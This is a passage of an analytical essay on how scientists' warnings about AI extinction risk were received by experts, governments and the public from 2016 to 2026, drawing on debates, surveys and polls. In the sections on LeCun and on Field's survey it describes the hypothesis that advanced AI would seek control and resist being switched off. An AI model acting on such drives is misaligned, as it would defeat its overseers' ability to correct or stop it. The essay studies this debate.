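LeCun thought Hinton and Bengio were wrong, and nobody could dismiss him as an outsider because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award with them.

LeCun did not deny that machines would become more intelligent than people. He argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers would make such machines docile because nobody would be foolish enough to build an unsafe one. If malicious people used AI as a weapon, he expected their opponents to have better AI. He also doubted that language models would reach human level. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his view that they cannot understand the physical world, remember things persistently, reason or plan, and that they spend the same amount of computation on each response however hard the question is. Part of this criticism no longer applies to newer models that work through a problem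 at length before answering. He still thought that human-level AI might arrive within five to ten years, probably from other designs, which would pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails.

Unlike Bengio's reassurance of 2016, LeCun's depended mainly on how people would design advanced AI, so progress alone could not refute it.

It does not fully answer Hinton, who did not assume that a machine will want to dominate anybody, only that gaining control is a useful step in almost any task. LeCun could reply that guardrails would forbid that step. The two men would then disagree about whether engineers can write guardrails that hold for a machine more intelligent than themselves, and whether everyone who builds such a machine will include them. LeCun expected engineers to improve safety by trial and error, as they do with other technologies, but that works only if people survive the errors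 with enough control to try again.

In October 2023 LeCun attacked the statement's signatories on different grounds. In a post reproduced by DailyAI, he said that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. He told Tegmark that he, along with Hinton and Bengio, was "giving ammunition" to those who wanted to ban open AI research. LeCun feared that a few companies in China and on the American west coast would end up controlling AI. In NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, Hassabis rejected most of this and said that people should discuss how to control superintelligent AI well before anything dangerous happened.

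In June 2023, Ng (2023) wrote respectfully of Hinton and Bengio in *Existential Risk?* but admitted that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. By October he was saying that big technology companies were lying about the risks to shut down competition. LeCun was less harsh about the companies. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* reports that he thought some of the leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong, and that they had a superiority complex. Hinton answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which was hard to reconcile with a conspiracy of technology companies.

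LeCun's position also suited his employer. Meta was giving away its LLaMA language models for anyone to use and modify, so restrictions on open models would have hurt Meta more than OpenAI or Google. A reader who discounts Hassabis's opinion because of his job at Google should also discount LeCun's because of his job at Meta.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, asked an audience to vote on whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark argued that it did. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it did not. (She is not related to the campaign of Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-author.)

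Karl von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, set out what he took to be the speakers' positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023):

| Question | Bengio and Tegmark | LeCun | Melanie Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, though important elements are missing | No |
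| Would it seek power? | Yes | No, people will make it docile | No, AI has no will of its own |
| Could malicious people use AI to cause an existential catastrophe? | Yes | No, their opponents will have better AI | No, AI will not make existing threats much worse |
| What is the main cost of worrying or not worrying? | People may fail to prevent the worst outcomes | Too much caution stifles innovation | Worrying distracts people from present harms |

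LeCun and Melanie Mitchell rejected the motion for reasons that partly conflict. According to *Munk Debate on AI*, a forum post, her central view was that superhuman AI is too far off to take seriously, which LeCun did not believe. Someone could vote with them because such machines were impossible for now, or because they would be safe. Mitchell also argued that a superintelligent machine would be clever enough to understand what people really wanted. One of von Wendt's readers gave the usual reply, that a machine could understand this and still not pursue it.

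The speakers' estimates of the danger also differed enormously. Tegmark put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. LeCun thought it was about as likely as an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Von Wendt at first reported that Bengio put the risk at 10% to 50%, but Bengio wrote in to correct him. Bengio's figure was the probability of superhuman AI, not of catastrophe, and it came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

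Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, which Bengio and Tegmark supported, and 33% disagreed, while 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email afterwards. An early result put agreement at 61%, but the final count was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for LeCun and Melanie Mitchell because the winner is the side that gains votes, although most voters still agreed with the motion.

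The number of people who voted by email is unknown, and those who did may have differed from those who did not. The change was also small, at three percentage points. If the two polls had been separate random samples, each would have needed about 1,900 voters for that change to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The result is therefore not evidence that either side persuaded many people. The audience had also chosen to attend a debate about AI, so its 67% is a poor measure of public opinion. Each side included a Turing Award winner, so the audience could not use the award to decide whom to believe.

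### Whether building AI makes someone an expert on its dangers

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all had contributory expertise in deep learning but disagreed about the risk of extinction, so that expertise evidently did not settle the question. Bengio was fairly new to AI safety. He told von Wendt that he had read a few papers on the subject over about a decade but had only recently begun to write about it. Hinton had said in May that he had always more or less ignored the possibility of extinction.

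For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He asked how well they knew several ideas, including instrumental convergence, and 111 replied. Instrumental convergence, which underlies both Bostrom's argument and Hinton's, is the idea that intelligent systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as preventing anyone from switching them off.

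Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. By comparison, 2% were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. Some people may have known the idea without its name, since 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field's abstract mistakenly describes the 21% as the only ones who had "heard of" instrumental convergence. The survey had a separate answer for people who had merely heard of it.

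About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements, since the figures add up to 121%. Someone can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that people exaggerate it. Quoting only the 78% makes researchers sound more alarmed than they were.

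Field found that the people least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned, and suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% thought that people could always just switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the worry may come first. The link is also modest, with a correlation of −0.23 between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated, so either one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

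His sample may also lean towards concern, because people interested in safety were probably more likely to reply. Safety researchers made up 9% of the respondents, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

Field also had respondents read one of four articles, chosen at random. One was by Russell, and another was an ordinary magazine story about AI that did not mention existential risk. Readers rated Russell's article the most convincing, but no article produced a statistically significant change in their beliefs. Only 87 people got that far, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that reading a short article by an eminent colleague does not make researchers abandon settled opinions.

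The research group AI Impacts surveyed far more researchers, receiving answers in late 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. Field reports that roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. When AI Impacts asked specifically about human extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, even though this cannot be more probable than extinction or disempowerment from all AI-related causes combined. Respondents who gave a higher number just because the question mentioned a cause probably did not have precise estimates in mind.

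The median probability of an extremely bad outcome had also been 5% in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022. The typical machine learning researcher who answered these surveys was therefore giving extinction a small but serious probability years before Hinton and Bengio spoke out. The scientists' warnings of 2023 made this concern more visible, but the median did not rise afterwards. Respondents did come to expect faster progress. In 2022 they gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060, and a year later they gave even odds of this happening by 2047.

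The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of specialists in various catastrophic risks with those of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The two groups exchanged arguments in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The median AI specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments, but months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

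The superforecasters had better track records, which Goldman thinks may be a novice's best evidence. But they earned them on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions. The specialists may have entered the field because they were already worried, like the astrophysicists in Alexander's comments section who believed in microbes on Mars. On one of the tournament's shorter-term questions, the superforecasters expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. The specialists' forecast was closer, but that does not show that they were right about extinction.

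### The appeals of 2025

In 2025 the scientists appeared beside celebrities and politicians again. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, the actor Stephen Fry and former heads of state. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. Their suggestions included a ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

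The Future of Life Institute went further in October with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

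Hinton and Bengio were on the same list, so Prince Harry did not have to supply the scientific authority, as Hawking had in 2014. His name could bring the warning to people who do not follow AI, and including both Rice and Bannon could show that the warning was not partisan. By Goldman's reasoning, none of this makes the claim more likely to be true. Non-experts were better placed to speak for the second condition, public support, than for the first.

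The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign this time. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not signed the pause letter either, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the extinction statement, which did not call for a halt to any of their work.

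## How governments answered the claim in 2016 and in 2023

On 12 October 2016, White House officials and a committee of British MPs each published a report on AI. Both groups knew of the celebrity warnings, but neither proposed rules for superintelligence. In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm.

### The White House report of October 2016

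In 2016, the US National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* described how superintelligent machines might escape human control and leave people "extinct at worst". The council concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It thought machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years, and said private-sector experts agreed that this was at least decades away.

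They also argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. This argument could hold even if the fears were justified, but only if superintelligence was still a long way off. A government that expected it within a few years might want to license or halt the training of large systems, which it would be unlikely to do just to protect privacy.

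In this passage, the officials did not name anyone who had given a warning. They wrote only that "some influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to the fears, and contrasted this with the hopes of "many researchers" that AI would be a helper and teammate to people. Readers would have thought the worry came from business people rather than researchers. Yet one page earlier, the officials had taken a definition of AI from the textbook by Russell, a researcher who was among the most worried.

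AI researchers' societies had encouraged this contrast. The White House had asked for comments and received 161, some of which appear in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Stephen Smith wrote for the AAAI that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, which he associated with Bostrom's book and with "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines". Sven Koenig, for the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, complained that the media featured "celebrity non-experts". But Smith also wanted some of the research that these prominent figures wanted. He wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions that people could no longer oversee.

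MIRI chose these extracts because they dealt with safety, so they do not show what the 161 respondents thought on average. But people other than celebrities were also worried. Manuel Beltran of the aircraft maker Boeing, for example, wrote that human-level AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

Barack Obama, then president, told *Wired* that he and others had spoken to "folks like Elon Musk" about superintelligence. He thought it prudent to decide which signs would show that general AI was approaching, but he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. Musk's fame and money had evidently got him a hearing at the top of the government and may have helped to get superintelligence into the report, but the government did not make it a priority.

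### The British committees of 2016 and 2018

When the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began taking evidence in May 2016, its chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened by quoting Musk's remark about summoning the demon. She asked Nick Jennings, an AI professor, what people could realistically expect. He answered that general AI was "an extremely long way away".

In its 2016 report *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted the 2014 warning by "Professor Stephen Hawking and others" against dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. It named the others, including Russell, only in a footnote. The quotation had no visible effect on the committee's recommendations. The committee thought it was too soon to regulate the whole field, and asked for a permanent commission to study AI's ethical, social and legal effects. Its list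 of serious issues included bias, privacy, accountability and safety, but not superintelligence. In a passage on checking that systems work as intended, it cited a paper on AI safety whose first author was Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was blunter in its report *AI in the UK* (2018). It found many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality", and thought the real risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It said there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI, citing evidence from Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher at Oxford. The committee rejected AI-specific regulation for the time being and proposed five ethical principles. It also wanted the government to convene a global summit on rules for AI, five years before Britain held one. British politicians therefore had reasons unrelated to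 extinction for wanting such a summit.

### Galanos's complaint that experts were missing

Galanos compiled a chronology of press statements by "expanding experts" such as Hawking and Musk, and traced how the statements influenced policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. Galanos criticized the "overall absence of experts in these debates" and recommended that governments include AI experts when making policy.

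The British and American reports support the first part of this account, since Hawking and Musk clearly affected what politicians talked about. Hawking and Musk had much less effect on what the politicians recommended. A chronology can show that a phrase passed from a newspaper into an official document, but not whether the people who repeated it accepted the idea. The White House officials largely rejected it.

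The complaint about missing experts does not fit the witness lists. Of the twelve people who gave oral evidence to the MPs in 2016, at least three did research in AI or machine learning: Jennings, Stephen Muggleton (representing the AAAI) and Michael Osborne of Oxford. Others came from robotics and from Microsoft. Neither Hawking nor Musk was a witness. Three of the MPs also questioned Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman at DeepMind. The Lords committee heard 57 witnesses, employed a specialist adviser, and had a lesson in programming a neural network.

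Galanos's complaint fits the debate in the press better. It also partly applies to the passage where the MPs raised the possibility of highly intelligent machines, because they quoted Hawking instead of one of their own witnesses. But including more AI experts would probably not have made the reports more alarming. Scientists already had a good deal of influence on officials in the first period, and they used it to reassure them. Politicians who consulted AI experts in 2016 and 2018 mostly heard that superintelligence was remote, and they believed it.

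### The Senate, Brussels and Bletchley

In 2016 British MPs quoted celebrities who were not present and then heard from calmer researchers, but in 2023 US senators heard the warning directly from some of the most eminent AI scientists. On 25 July Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Bengio said he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now considered it possible within years. Amodei concentrated on a nearer danger, that AI might within two or three years help many more people to make biological weapons. Russell wanted a regulator able to remove unsafe systems from the market. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system, which Congress did not enact.

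The same month, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) treat her speech as evidence that the idea of catastrophic AI was already affecting policy. She attributed the statement to AI developers, academics and other experts, so she relied on the authority of companies as well as scientists. She also used the speech to promote the EU's AI Act. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT and the 2023 warnings, so neither can explain why Europe began to write it.

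Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, also quoted the extinction statement in a speech on 26 October. He described its signatories as leading AI experts, but told the public not to lose sleep over the risk. A week later he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments including those of the United States and China recognised that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They mentioned problems of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation, but did not use the word "extinction". They promised research and further meetings but accepted no binding limits.

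In the 2016 White House report, officials had treated loss of control as a speculative problem for later decades, whereas in the 2023 declaration governments connected it with the kind of model that companies were already building. Celebrities were still involved in 2023, as Musk attended the summit and Sunak interviewed him on stage when it ended.

### Scientists, companies or ChatGPT

Officials who quote a scientist to justify a decision may have made it for other reasons. The order of events in Britain suggests that other influences came first.

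- January 2023: The chair of a new House of Commons inquiry into AI began by reading out questions that ChatGPT had written for him in two seconds. His predecessor had begun with Musk.
- 24 April: The government announced £100 million for a taskforce on models of the kind behind ChatGPT. *The New York Times* did not report Hinton's departure from Google until a week later.
- 24 May: Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six days before the extinction statement.
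- 7 June: Sunak announced the summit.

ChatGPT had therefore put AI on the political agenda before Hinton and Bengio became its best-known critics. Scientists were still giving warnings, however. Osborne, who had given evidence in 2016, returned in January 2023, four months before Hinton's interviews, and he and a colleague told MPs that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival. Hinton's interviews came before Sunak met the companies, so they could have influenced him.

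O'Shaughnessy (2023) makes the case for company influence in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He points out that Sunak referred to the threat of superintelligent AI after meeting the company heads. He also describes the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI developers that summer. These covered only models more powerful than any then available, as OpenAI and others had wanted, and left the companies largely free to keep selling existing products. The commitments are better evidence of lobbying than the meeting is, because their terms matched what OpenAI had asked for.

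Hassabis and Amodei were both scientists and company executives, which makes it hard to separate the companies from the scientists. A politician could hear from an executive and believe he was taking scientific advice. Joe Biden, then US president, said after an Oval Office meeting that some people feared AI could "overtake human thinking and planning", and he described the people he had met as leading scientists.

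Official appointments are the clearest sign that scientific standing mattered. After Bletchley, the British government chose Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI safety. Bareis and colleagues note that in 2024 the European Commission also made him chair of a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Politicians had quoted Hawking and Musk, but no government had given either of them a comparable job in assessing AI. A Turing Award winner is a much more obvious choice to chair a technical committee than a celebrity without a background in AI.

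Later events show the limits of this influence. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety had helped draft. It would have required safety tests for the largest models and made developers liable for catastrophes. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports that governments turned away from existential risk at the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. Hinton, who had won a Nobel Prize four months earlier, was still giving the same warning, but the governments had changed. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

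Vance's speech also counts against the claim by Bareis and colleagues that Musk's alliance with Donald Trump and the venture capitalists' ties to Vance brought existential risk to the centre of American policy. Access to a president was not enough to make existential risk a priority in 2016 or in early 2025.

### Whether the warnings misdirected policy

O'Shaughnessy thought that fear of superintelligence could damage policy in three ways. It could distract officials from problems such as privacy and discrimination, as critics of the pause letter had also warned. Officials might accept expensive measures, such as licences that small companies could not afford or tighter restrictions on selling chips to China, to guard against a danger that never arrives. And if they treated AI as a national security matter, they would discuss it in closed meetings without civil rights groups or poorer countries.

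O'Shaughnessy's best example is Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023, when Altman said his proposed licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". O'Shaughnessy argues that by talking about future systems, Altman avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright, which affected OpenAI's profits immediately. The senators could have insisted on an answer, but the example shows how a company might benefit from a warning even if everyone who gives it is sincere.

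Some politicians agreed. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, suggested in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit that losing health care because of a faulty algorithm is existential for the patient, much as Whittaker had argued against Hinton. In 2024 a Lords committee warned that the government's view of AI safety was too narrow and that it should pay more attention to AI's opportunities. Decision Marketing's *Govt's AI apocalypse fears 'put UK tech goldrush at risk'* reports that the committee also saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture. Harris wanted more protection from existing AI, while the peers mainly worried that British companies would miss out on a boom.

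The philosopher Huw Price, who had sent evidence to both the White House and the MPs in 2016, gave the main reply. In *Big bang, low bar* he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it, and so calling extinction speculative is not enough reason to neglect it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average.

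Price's principle is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it does not show that any particular law would reduce it or do more good than harm. O'Shaughnessy's complaint about licences therefore still stands. His complaint about neglect is harder to assess, because governments often dealt with both kinds of risk together. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models, and also told agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms. The AI Act also covers both kinds of risk. No one knows how much more governments would have done about existing harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

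Brookings gave another reason for dealing with present harms first, which was that general intelligence seemed remote and there was plenty of time. The White House made the same argument in 2016, and it has the same weakness here. Brookings based it partly on the view that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, and progress since 2025 has overturned that view.

### What governments had made binding by the end of 2026

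British peers debated superintelligence several times in January 2026. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows one peer asking the government to protect humanity from extinction and fearing that only about five years remained. Both sides could still find experts to support them, and on 3 February Lord Ranger told the House that most experts expected general AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Hansard, 2026).

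Defenders of the warnings now had more authorities to cite. In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, a former defence secretary argued that superintelligence should be prohibited because leading scientists and "even the CEOs of the top AI companies" had called it an existential risk. The word "even" suggests that he expected readers to be more impressed by an admission from the companies. According to Hansard, another peer quoted the government's own AI Security Institute, which had written of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights still cited Hawking, reading out his remark to the BBC to introduce a session with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who could make the case himself.

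The minister who answered the debate on 29 January praised the institute, which had tested more than 30 models, but was "unable to speculate" about new laws, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In a statement from his office on 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further and called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He planned to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. But *Business Quarter* reported in December that he had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. His call therefore created no legal duty for any company.

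American policy also relied mostly on promises. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In September 2026 he signed an accord with leading AI companies, and Reuters reported in December that six of them had made voluntary commitments to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. California had passed a law, narrower than SB 1047, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

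The EU has gone furthest. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice that Bengio helped to write lists loss of control as one of these risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. His work on the code is the most direct way that any of the scientists who warned about AI has affected a legal obligation. Even so, the Act lets companies build superintelligence if they manage the risks, and no government has adopted the ban that Hinton and Bengio called for in 2025.

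## What polls and experiments show about the messenger's effect

Governments gave Bengio jobs they had never offered to Hawking or Musk, but that does not show the public found him more convincing. The simplest check is to compare answers to the same poll question before and after May 2023, when Hinton left Google and the extinction statement came out. The published results of such polls do not separate people who had heard of Hinton or Bengio from those who had not, so they can show whether worry rose around the time of the scientists' warnings, but not whether the warnings caused the increase.

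### Worry in 2015 and in January 2023

Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 Americans between 30 March and 2 April 2015, two months after Gates's answer on Reddit, and asked how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In that poll, 44% were very or somewhat worried and 55% were not. When Monmouth University (2023) put the same question to 805 people in late January 2023, 55% were worried and 44% were not. The second poll had a margin of error of 5.7 points, but chance would still not easily produce an 11-point rise.

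Both polls came before the pause letter and Hinton's interviews, so the scientists' warnings of 2023 could not have contributed to this rise. The best-known celebrity warnings came before the first poll, so they could have contributed only through a delayed effect, like the one Hovland and Weiss found when students forgot which source they had distrusted. Monmouth had not asked the question before 2014, so nobody can tell how much of the 44% in the first poll was due to Hawking, Musk and Gates.

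In the 2015 poll, people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were about as worried (44%) as people who had heard a little (42%) or nothing (47%), which suggests that the celebrities had little effect. If they had frightened their audience, those who followed AI news would probably have been the most worried. But the same people may also have read the researchers' reassurances. College graduates had heard the most about AI and were the least worried, at 28%.

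Of the fears that Monmouth measured in both 2015 and 2023, only the fear for human survival clearly grew. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good barely changed, from 42% to 41%, and another polling firm had found 39% in 1987. Worry about jobs did not change either.

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the broader question of whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. Yearly figures cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings. This general concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, although Hinton and Bengio went on giving warnings.

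### YouGov's question from 2023 to 2026

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race. It asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 1,989 on 20 November. The trade publication MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published two more.

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned | What had happened by then |
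|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | The pause letter had come out five days earlier |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | Hinton had left Google, and the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit had followed |
| Late November 2024 | 36% | Hinton had won the Nobel Prize |
| March 2025 | 37% | The Paris summit had turned away from existential risk |
| June 2025 | 43% | |

Concern fell by three points in the months when the most-cited scientists in the field told the public that AI might cause extinction. Differences between samples could explain a change that small. The lowest figure came soon after Hinton received the Nobel Prize. If his standing had a large and lasting effect on public concern, it should have appeared in these figures.

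The scientists may still have had an effect, because concern might have fallen further without them. The April poll is also an imperfect baseline, because Bengio already headed the pause letter's list of signatories and the previous question had told respondents about the letter's "profound risks". To test whether this had distorted the answers, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people a week later. It asked about extinction before mentioning a pause and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. The result was again 46%.

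Answers to this question measure belief only loosely, because people who say they are concerned may mean that they think extinction is likely, or only that it would be terrible. In the second April poll, 43% said they were concerned about human extinction from any cause, but a larger share then said they were concerned about extinction from AI alone. Later in the same poll, 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity.

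People seem more willing to endorse the extinction statement than to say they are concerned. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the statement. But the statement is about what governments should prioritize, and people can want precautions against a danger that seems remote to them. No matching poll exists from before 30 May 2023, so the 70% figure cannot show that the signatories persuaded anyone.

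The statement did briefly get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" between August 2021 and September 2025 peaked in late May 2023. Searches rose from a very low base, and the Bletchley summit that November had little effect on them. Neri and Cozman found a similar pattern on Twitter for the celebrities' warnings of 2014, which people evidently noticed but may not have believed.

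By 2026 worry about AI had grown again, though unevenly. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39%. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Scientists had been giving the same warning since 2023, when the two groups hardly differed, so any greater faith liberals have in scientists cannot explain the change by itself. Something later must have raised liberals' concern or made them more willing to listen.

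Three other polls from 2026 show how much depends on the wording:

- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct.
- The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. It appeared eight days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic.
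- Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the share who were concerned about a possible threat to human survival at 73%.

The warnings from inside the companies may partly explain the September figures, but nobody can say how much without an August poll that used the same wording.

Jain also found that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and included AI. So roughly one in fourteen of the people who expected extinction gave AI that priority, barely more than the share among all voters. These people may care about the risk and still put the cost of living first, so the result doesn't show that they "don't care", as Jain's headline puts it. It does suggest that many people hold this belief lightly, whoever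 they got it from.

### ChatGPT as a rival explanation

Better evidence for the effect of ChatGPT comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that wants the public to know more about the danger. In December 2022 and April 2023, before showing people anything about AI, it asked them to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI rose from 6.9% to 12.3%. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but 12.3% is 178% of 6.9%, so the rise is 78%.

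This measure has an advantage over YouGov's because someone who thinks of AI unprompted already has it in mind, whereas almost anyone can say they are somewhat concerned when a pollster brings it up. However, the December sample included Dutch as well as American residents, while the April sample included only Americans, so part of the rise may reflect a difference between countries.

The second survey ended before Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. The Observatory thought media coverage of ChatGPT was the likely cause, and at least 80% of participants in each April survey knew of the program. In Monmouth's January poll, 60% of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT or similar products. The pause letter may have contributed, since it came out just before the April survey, but most of the press had presented it as Musk's.

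People who use AI worry about it more. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so users were not simply more anxious in general. Age may explain some of the gap, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned about AI as those over 65 and probably use it more. Using AI does not make people dislike it, though. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of weekly users expected AI to benefit society.

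But better AI does not fully explain the pattern. AI systems improved a great deal between April 2023 and the end of 2024, while concern in YouGov's polls fell ten points. People may react most strongly when they first see a machine hold a conversation, and less to each later improvement. The coverage that introduced them to ChatGPT also quoted people who feared it, so they encountered the technology and the messengers at the same time.

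### People's answers before and after a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory mainly wanted to find out which news items changed people's minds. Its first study, by Alexia Georgiadis, had 500 participants in ten groups of 50. Each group answered questions about extinction, read or watched one item, and answered the questions again. According to the Observatory, 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the group, then ranked AI higher as a cause of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. The participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

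The Observatory had no control group of people who read something irrelevant. Participants who answer the same question twice, with an alarming article in between, can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. The Observatory measured the change immediately, so it could not tell how long it lasted. It recruited people through Prolific, an online service whose American members, as one reader pointed out, are more liberal and more educated than the public.

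One of the most effective items was a CNN clip featuring Hawking. One reader suggested that it might have worked because Hawking was known as a genius and was less politically divisive than Musk. Another reader disagreed, because a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had done no better than average. Most of the CNN clip was an interview with James Barrat, who wrote a book on the dangers of AI and whom this reader thought a very smooth speaker. Both items also mentioned Musk. The comparison is a good reason not to credit Hawking for the result, but it does not show that Barrat was responsible, because the clip and the article also differed in length, medium and argument.

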